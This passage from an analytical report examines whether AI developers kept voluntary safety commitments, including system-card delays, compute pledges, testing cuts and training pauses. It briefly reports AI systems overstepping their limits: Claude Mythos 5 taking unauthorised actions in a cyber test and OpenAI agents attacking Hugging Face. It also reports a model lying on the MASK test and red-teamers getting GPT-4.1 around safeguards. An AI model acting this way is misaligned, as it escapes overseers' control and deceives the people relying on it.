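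The evidence also ends before the most important tests of restraint in 2026, including OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August. In July the institute could report only that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a slowdown or pause if several companies and countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and that none had offered to go first. OpenAI's slowdown a month later was better than its stated position.

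### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because the sixteen original signatories had to publish a safety framework by a fixed deadline, the French summit of February 2025. Publishing a framework is also much easier than pausing. Google DeepMind updated its framework and Meta published its first in the week before the summit, so the deadline evidently had some effect.

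Other signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current, at least three months after the deadline. Even if all twelve were original signatories, four of the sixteen would still have had no published policy.

The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Publishing one would not have required Z.ai to delay a model or turn away a customer. The reviewers thought its rating largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than its own leadership on safety, and described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

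## Which promised safety reports, tests and resources came late or not at all?

Besides promising frameworks, developers promised to report on each important model, to follow their own rules about testing and safeguards, and in one case to give safety researchers a fixed share of computing power. Several times between 2023 and 2026, a developer kept such a promise late or not at all, without withdrawing it.

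When a system card is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tested the model, whether the model crossed a threshold or whether the required safeguards were working at launch. They have to take the company's word for everything else in its framework. A rewritten rule is easier to check. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old and new texts and see what had been removed.

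Publishing a system card is also much less of a burden than a pause. A developer that has already run its tests only has to write up the results, though a company in a hurry may have to delay the launch until the card is ready.

### What the companies had agreed to publish

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three promises that applied to Google by 2025. Under the White House commitments of 2023, Google's reports were to cover safety tests, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attacks by testers. Under a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed later that year, Google was to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations. In Seoul, it promised to explain whether outsiders, such as governments, had helped to assess the risks. OpenAI had made similar promises, while xAI had signed only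 the Seoul commitments.

None of these texts sets a deadline in days, so a company can always say that its report is still coming. Companies usually publish the card with the model, and Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would require this.

### Four disputed releases

| Model | Release | System card | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | It had tested the model before release, and a report was "forthcoming" |
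| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | Never closed | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None; an adviser said that xAI had run tests |
| Google's update of Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | A week later, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days, if both ran on the same model | The update used an older model that Google had already tested |

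**Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Promptfoo's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) gives the launch date. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it would struggle to argue that the model was too weak for the White House commitments to apply. The card Google eventually published, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, along with regular reports on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments.

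In its timetable, Google treated a preview as less than a full release. The White House commitments covered public releases and do not clearly make that distinction, and people could already use the preview through Google's AI Studio and Gemini Advanced. A preview may well be unfinished, but people can still misuse it. Google's better defence is that nobody had set a deadline.

A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable and to name the outside testers. Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the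 UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, though it had not answered when Fortune asked about that testing in April.

**GPT-4.1.** OpenAI never planned a system card for this model. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said this was because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Judged by the text of the commitments, this is the strongest of the defences. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already available, so OpenAI probably did not break its promise.

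However, CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models, which it did not do for GPT-4.1. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to get around safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, so a new model can be less safe than the one it replaces even if it isn't the most capable available. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 only to developers, but it later gave the model to paying ChatGPT users and a smaller version to everyone. Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish tests of powerful models.

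Grok 4's model card took the longest to appear, and xAI gave no reason for the delay. The company released the model on 9 July, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. Eight days later, it had published no safety report, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), and it did not answer Nolan's questions. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

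xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's biology skills as its area of highest concern. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% in the consumer product, while human experts score 22.1%. xAI wrote that it had added filters against biological weapons because of these abilities. The Seoul signatories may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but xAI can hardly have thought these figures too sensitive, since it published them six weeks after launch.

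A late card has another weakness, because it may describe a product that has changed since launch. xAI reported on the versions "now available" to customers and on safeguards in place "as of this writing". It had already altered the model's standing instructions at least once in July, after Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the card whether the biology filters were running on 9 July. (The card carries the date of its last update, so xAI may have published a first version a little earlier.)

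The 2026 case, Gemini 3 Deep Think, is less certain. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, Brittney Gallagher reports that the updated reasoning mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that its existing tests applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

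She may be wrong about that, but Google's first answer was weak either way. Its framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles surely counts, whatever model produced it. The extra tests may have satisfied that rule, but the public learned of them only because somebody asked twice.

Nolan and Kahn reported that OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that carries out long research tasks, weeks before publishing its system card. Critics also said Meta's card for Llama 4 was too short.

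### When the report is on time but the safeguards are in dispute

OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in early February 2026. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the High level in cybersecurity, which under the 2025 framework calls for safeguards against misconduct by the model itself. Using information from the card, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this separate promise by not putting the safeguards in place.

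OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model can also work independently for long periods, and it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

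The critics have the better argument. OpenAI had ten months to add the second condition to its framework, but instead explained it in the report on the first model that needed it. This resembles avoidance more than learning. Still, the dispute was possible only because OpenAI published that report on time and was fairly frank in it. Gallagher points to a passage on page 29 where OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

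xAI's own figures exposed a similar problem. The company published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline, but much of it consisted of placeholders. A fuller version followed six months later. According to Gallagher, it included a clear limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

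xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on a computer than in those that only chat. Her point is sound, and the rule as she describes it had no exception for coding. The case bears out the view of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that xAI's thresholds do not bind it. The company had fixed a number that anyone could check and then released a model that failed the test by a wide margin.

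### Reports that arrived with the model

Many reports came out on time. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under its 2025 framework. In it, OpenAI stated that neither model reached the High level in any of the three areas it tracks. This somewhat supports the company's defence of GPT-4.1, because it did report on the models it considered its best.

Google's reporting improved after the complaints. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025, the same month it released the model, and wrote that the card held more essential information than earlier ones. That month it also published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on the severe risks that its framework covers. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also appeared in the same month as its model.

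xAI has made cards a routine too. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November 2025, it described tests it had run before deployment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April, and in its card for Grok 4.6 xAI specified that its results came from the final deployed version unless it stated otherwise. That removes one of the doubts about the Grok 4 card, though the existence of these later cards does not prove that each was on time.

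These examples can't be used to calculate a reliable rate of lateness, because critics write about missing reports and seldom about punctual ones. The clearest failures all occurred between early 2025 and August 2025 and involved three of the leading developers. Since then, disputes have mostly been about what a report contains or which model it covers. Criticism may have helped make reports more punctual, but California has also required a transparency report for each released model since January 2026, so the improvement is weaker evidence that developers keep such promises on their own.

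### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made the largest of the broken resource promises in July 2023, when it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

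Six people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, including spare capacity available between quarterly budgets. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

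The New Yorker later reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to four people who worked on or closely with it. A researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

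OpenAI's wording was ambiguous, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. If OpenAI had spread the total evenly, the team should have had about 4% by the time it closed. The New Yorker's figure is lower, but the two are not strictly comparable, because that figure is a share of the company's computing power in general, not of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. On the most generous reading, in which most of the computing power was due in the last year, OpenAI was not yet behind when it disbanded the team.

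That reading is hard to believe, given what people inside the company reported. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI might also argue that other safety work counts, because it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to one team. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach centred on testing models already in development, but they did not show that this work was receiving the missing share.

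The evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, some of whom had reason to resent how the team ended. They also had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back equity from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the terms. The sources agreed about the shortfall but disagreed about when the trouble began.

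This is a clearer test of self-enforcement than a late system card, because computing power used for safety research cannot also train or run a product. It is strong evidence against the broad motive. Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI gained goodwill among its staff by making the promise, before it had to provide the computing power. Concern about losing that goodwill was not enough to make it keep the promise. The case also counts somewhat against the narrow motive, because OpenAI had said that the problem might lead to human extinction. Its leaders may have thought extinction unlikely or the team's approach unpromising, but they did not say so when they made the pledge.

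### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter said that resources had also been cut, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless". Fortune (2024) had already reported that staff got nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch.

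When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which relies more on automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases. This is a reasonable defence for some tests. A computer can ask a model thousands of virology questions overnight, and a company that releases many small improvements does not need six months to test each one.

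Automation saves less time on tests that depend on people. Experts need time to find new ways around a model's safeguards, and a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory takes as long as the laboratory work. Some OpenAI researchers also complained that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, a problem that faster testing would not fix.

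OpenAI probably broke no written promise by shortening its tests. The White House commitments required internal and external testing but set no minimum length, and OpenAI's 2023 framework specified when to test but not for how long. A company can therefore follow such rules while testing much less than people expected when it made the promise. Even its staff may not notice such a reduction. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it, because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

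## When did developers hold back models or refuse contracts at a cost to themselves?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, which is the earliest clear case of a frontier developer keeping a finished model from its customers. Several more cases followed by December 2026, and the largest involved Anthropic, which restricted a model, refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed training. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that at many points "we have given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The evidence is good for the revenue but weaker for the lead, because most of these restrictions applied to customers and left the company free to develop stronger models.

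### Four cases before 2026

| Case | What the developer did | How long it lasted | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI | Held back a trained model | More than six months, until March 2023 | No, the first commitments came in July 2023 |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI | Limited a voice-copying tool to a few partners | Over a year from March 2024 | No |
| Open-weight model, OpenAI | Postponed the release for more tests | About three weeks, until 5 August 2025 | It required tests, but not this delay |
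| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | Released the model with stricter safeguards | From May 2025 onwards | Yes, though Anthropic applied the rule as a precaution |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it then spent more than six months making the model safer. The delay cost it half a year of sales of its best model. But some of that work also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, which made it a better product, and no rival was about to release anything comparable. Microsoft also put an early version into its Bing chatbot about five weeks before the official launch.

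OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It worried about impersonation, especially in an election year, and wanted banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities before such tools became common. Other companies, such as ElevenLabs, already sold voice cloning, so OpenAI gave up part of a growing market while doing little to stop determined fraudsters. The lost revenue was small compared with its ChatGPT sales.

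The open-weight model was a harder case because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once people had downloaded them. On 11 July 2025, days before the planned release, Sam Altman announced that the company needed more time for safety tests and did not know how much. He had already postponed the model in June, but for a research reason. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and concluded that this version did not reach the High level. OpenAI lost some attention from developers because of the delay, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's announcement.

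Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 added expense and inconvenience without delaying the launch. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the classifiers against biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. They also block some legitimate questions from scientists. Anthropic has kept the classifiers despite these drawbacks. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which a developer's safety framework clearly changed what it sold.

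### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones that defenders needed a head start. It gave access through Project Glasswing to companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

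The plan relied on the same model being useful to both attackers and defenders. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker who gets the model later can't exploit that flaw. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find, and it shrinks once another developer releases a model that is equally good at hacking.

Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

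Defenders mostly need to find flaws, but attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack, and the model improved most clearly at this second skill. That supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, but it also suggests that the chosen defenders may have gained less from early access than the company hoped.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The full restriction had therefore lasted 63 days, which is less than a third of the seven months by which Mythos was ahead of the trend. But the safeguards on Fable 5 meant that ordinary customers still did not get everything the model could do. (The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks that June, but that was not the company's choice.)

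Anthropic has not published what the restriction cost. In April its revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, or roughly $5 billion over nine weeks. If general access to Mythos would have raised sales by a tenth, Anthropic gave up around half a billion dollars, in addition to the free use. This is only an illustration, and the true figure would be lower if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many more customers.

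The harm to Anthropic's competitive position was probably smaller. The company could keep using Mythos in its own research while customers waited, and everybody learned from the announcement that it had an exceptionally capable model. A pause in training would have weakened its competitive position much more.

No written commitment required Anthropic to limit access to the model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covered cyberattacks, and Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the policy was not the reason for the limit. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up sales because it considers a model dangerous, but it doesn't show that a written threshold can make a developer hold a model back.

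### The refusal to the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. It ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

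In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Officials threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving that reliability. The limit on autonomous weapons is therefore closer to a safety threshold than a permanent ban, because better technology could lead the company to lift it.

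The next day, President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. That designation, intended mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also worked for the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

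Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After these rulings, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

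The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's total revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February. The designation was much more dangerous. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company asking for an injunction has good reason to stress its losses, and Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled by April. But Amodei knew about the threat when he refused, and he could not have known that a judge would block part of it or that sales would keep growing. The risk Anthropic accepted is therefore a better measure of its resolve than its eventual losses.

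The two limits were written in Anthropic's rules for customers and in its dealings with the Pentagon, but not in its safety framework. Anthropic was free to change them, just as it had been free to withdraw its promise to pause, which might have stopped its research. It withdrew that promise on 24 February. Two days later, Amodei refused the Pentagon and kept the two limits, although this might have cost the company billions in sales. Anthropic still held to both limits in July 2026.

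Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is this report's clearest case of a developer keeping a rule without outside enforcement. The rule was binding, Anthropic expected to lose something by keeping it, and the only authority involved was trying to make the company break it. The case is less informative about safety frameworks, because the Pentagon wanted permission to use an existing model in new ways, and Anthropic could refuse without stopping any development or falling behind in research.

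Anthropic similarly stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, more than the Pentagon contract could have brought in. No safety framework required this decision either. But it also kept a powerful tool from potential competitors, so the company's net loss was smaller than the lost revenue.

### A pause in the summer of 2026

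Until that summer, Anthropic had restrained its sales much more than its training. That changed after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had turned off the models' normal cyber safeguards for the tests.

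Anthropic then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so managers could not end the pause merely because they were impatient.

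Anthropic revealed the pause only around the start of September. In mid-August it had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed its latest safeguards. The dates suggest that some training had already stopped by then, so OpenAI may not have been the only developer slowing down when it held back Astra. The late disclosure also made the pause less useful as a signal, because rivals could not respond to a pause they did not know about.

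Anthropic lost several weeks of training to the pause, which also delayed an unknown number of features. It paused in response to things that had already gone wrong, apparently not because a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both described what they were doing as "pacing", and Axios remarked that neither was stopping.

### Amodei's first essay on pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models so that safety work could keep up. He said explicitly that he did not mean a halt to training or technical progress.

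His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but equally unruly group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

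Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them for longer. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers had models with the relevant faults to examine. The argument is reasonable, but it means he thought a delay had become more valuable in the same year that his company stopped promising one.

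He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that outsiders could check whether a company kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to take regardless of what other companies did. It has since begun working with outside evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommended similar steps for the industry. Outside evaluators see a company's secrets and may report embarrassing things, but they do not slow research much. Amodei wrote that the coordinated slowdown in the second step would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under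 the September plan, Anthropic would slow down substantially only if its competitors did too.

### The delay of the next model

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as people intend.

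*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement, in which Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

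News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) treated the training delay as a pause in the model's release. Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the pretraining delay separately from paused launches, which it listed among the company's voluntary safety practices.

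Lotz's account is the most convincing, because a training delay and a pause in launches affect different models. A pause in launches affects models that already exist, whereas the six-week training delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to pretrain and could not have released in November anyway. The delay may well push back that model's release. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not take anything away from current customers.

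Over the previous months, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. According to Nolan, it was now moving more than 100 people in addition to that group, including several senior leaders. The transfers may set Anthropic back more than the delay itself, because a training run that starts six weeks late can still go ahead as planned, while a team that has lost some of its best people works more slowly for as long as they are away.

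Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters. The company was also replacing some outside software with its own code, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. This work makes theft harder, which protects both the public and Anthropic's most valuable property.

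### How much did six weeks cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

The true loss was probably smaller. Deutscher reports that hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If the two delays are about equally long, the companies lose little ground to each other but some to other developers.

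Anthropic also kept doing research during the delay, so its staff could find better training methods to use when pretraining began in January. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. His figure measures how much time the world gains to prepare rather than how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, but both are smaller if better methods make up for most of the lost time.

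A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another reader replied that faking such a public claim would be a terrible idea, because somebody inside the company would probably expose it. The announcement alone doesn't let outsiders rule out the first explanation, because they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started on the next group. The reassignment of staff makes a purely cosmetic pause less likely. The embedded evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

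Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. They were up roughly 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion, so it could easily afford to wait. The week before the announcement, the shares had briefly fallen below their initial price of $83, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

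The rise cannot be credited entirely to the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to break encryption, and that may have impressed investors more. The prices of new shares also tend to swing widely. But the rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously damage the company. If so, the announcement is weaker evidence that the company made a sacrifice, though it is more encouraging for anyone who hopes that markets will tolerate caution.

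Anthropic's safety framework does not seem to have required the delay. The company had said on 10 November that it met its threshold for automated research, but meeting that threshold does not by itself require a delay. Amodei presented the higher standard as a recent choice by the company. Because the delay appears voluntary, Anthropic can end it whenever its leaders are satisfied. The delay was still in effect on 5 December.

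### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

Anthropic also announced an experiment in which, for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human involved or able to follow what is happening.

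Unlike a single delay, a waiting period adds a gap to every round of the process, so its effect accumulates if models begin to improve each other quickly. Lifland therefore thinks the 14-day waiting period could matter more than the six-week delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout such an acceleration, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

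Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, harshly criticizes Amodei's proposal in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he took the proposal to mean slowing to 50 km/h, though he thought the driver should stop. After the second, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. In what he considers an optimistic case, reaching the most dangerous capabilities would take six more generations of Claude, and six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days.

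Häggström is right that this is very little time if nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe. But the experiment has some value as practice, because Anthropic will learn whether it can keep a new model out of its research. That may be difficult when its staff use AI for almost everything.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic's experiment, which it will run alone, is less than a quarter as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much delay the company thinks it can accept while its competitors are not required to wait.

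Amodei also wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic promised in 2023 to follow a similar rule on its own, and dropped that promise in February 2026. Amodei evidently still thinks the rule is good, but wants it to bind every company at once.

### Do the sacrifices outweigh everything else?

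In October, Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a high commercial cost, including the biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He also counted the company's support for California's AI safety law and for export controls, its detailed reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He argued that these far outweighed the failings on Calvin's list.

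Calvin had pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also criticised the end of the promise to pause, a second, weaker safety framework, and a draft bill that would have overridden much of state law. Amodei said the spending was ordinary business and predated his appeal for a slower pace. He defended both framework changes as necessary for flexibility, but conceded that the company could have handled some other matters better, including the draft bill.

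The two lists are hard to compare because they mostly concern different things. Only about four of Amodei's examples involve a developer restricting a product or turning away a customer. Supporting a law or giving away stock may be admirable and expensive, but it does not test whether a company will hold back a dangerous model. Most of Calvin's examples are evidence that Anthropic was trying to move faster, which is what a slowdown would have to overcome. A company can turn down $200 million from the Pentagon and still spend far more on reaching the next model sooner.

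Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples came at a substantial cost and does not think they were schemes. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public could not see. After the November essay, he repeated in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing despite the short-term cost.

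## Were the commitments weakened because of competition, or because of what developers learned?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and gave both explanations. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling TIME that he saw little sense in making "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic also said experience had shown its capability thresholds to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

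If developers weakened their commitments because of competition, they will probably weaken other promises as those become harder to keep. If they were correcting mistakes, a less strict safety framework may still be a better one.

### What each explanation predicts

If competition is the cause, we would expect developers to loosen a rule shortly before it starts to burden them, and to cite their rivals when they do. We would also expect the change to spread from company to company.

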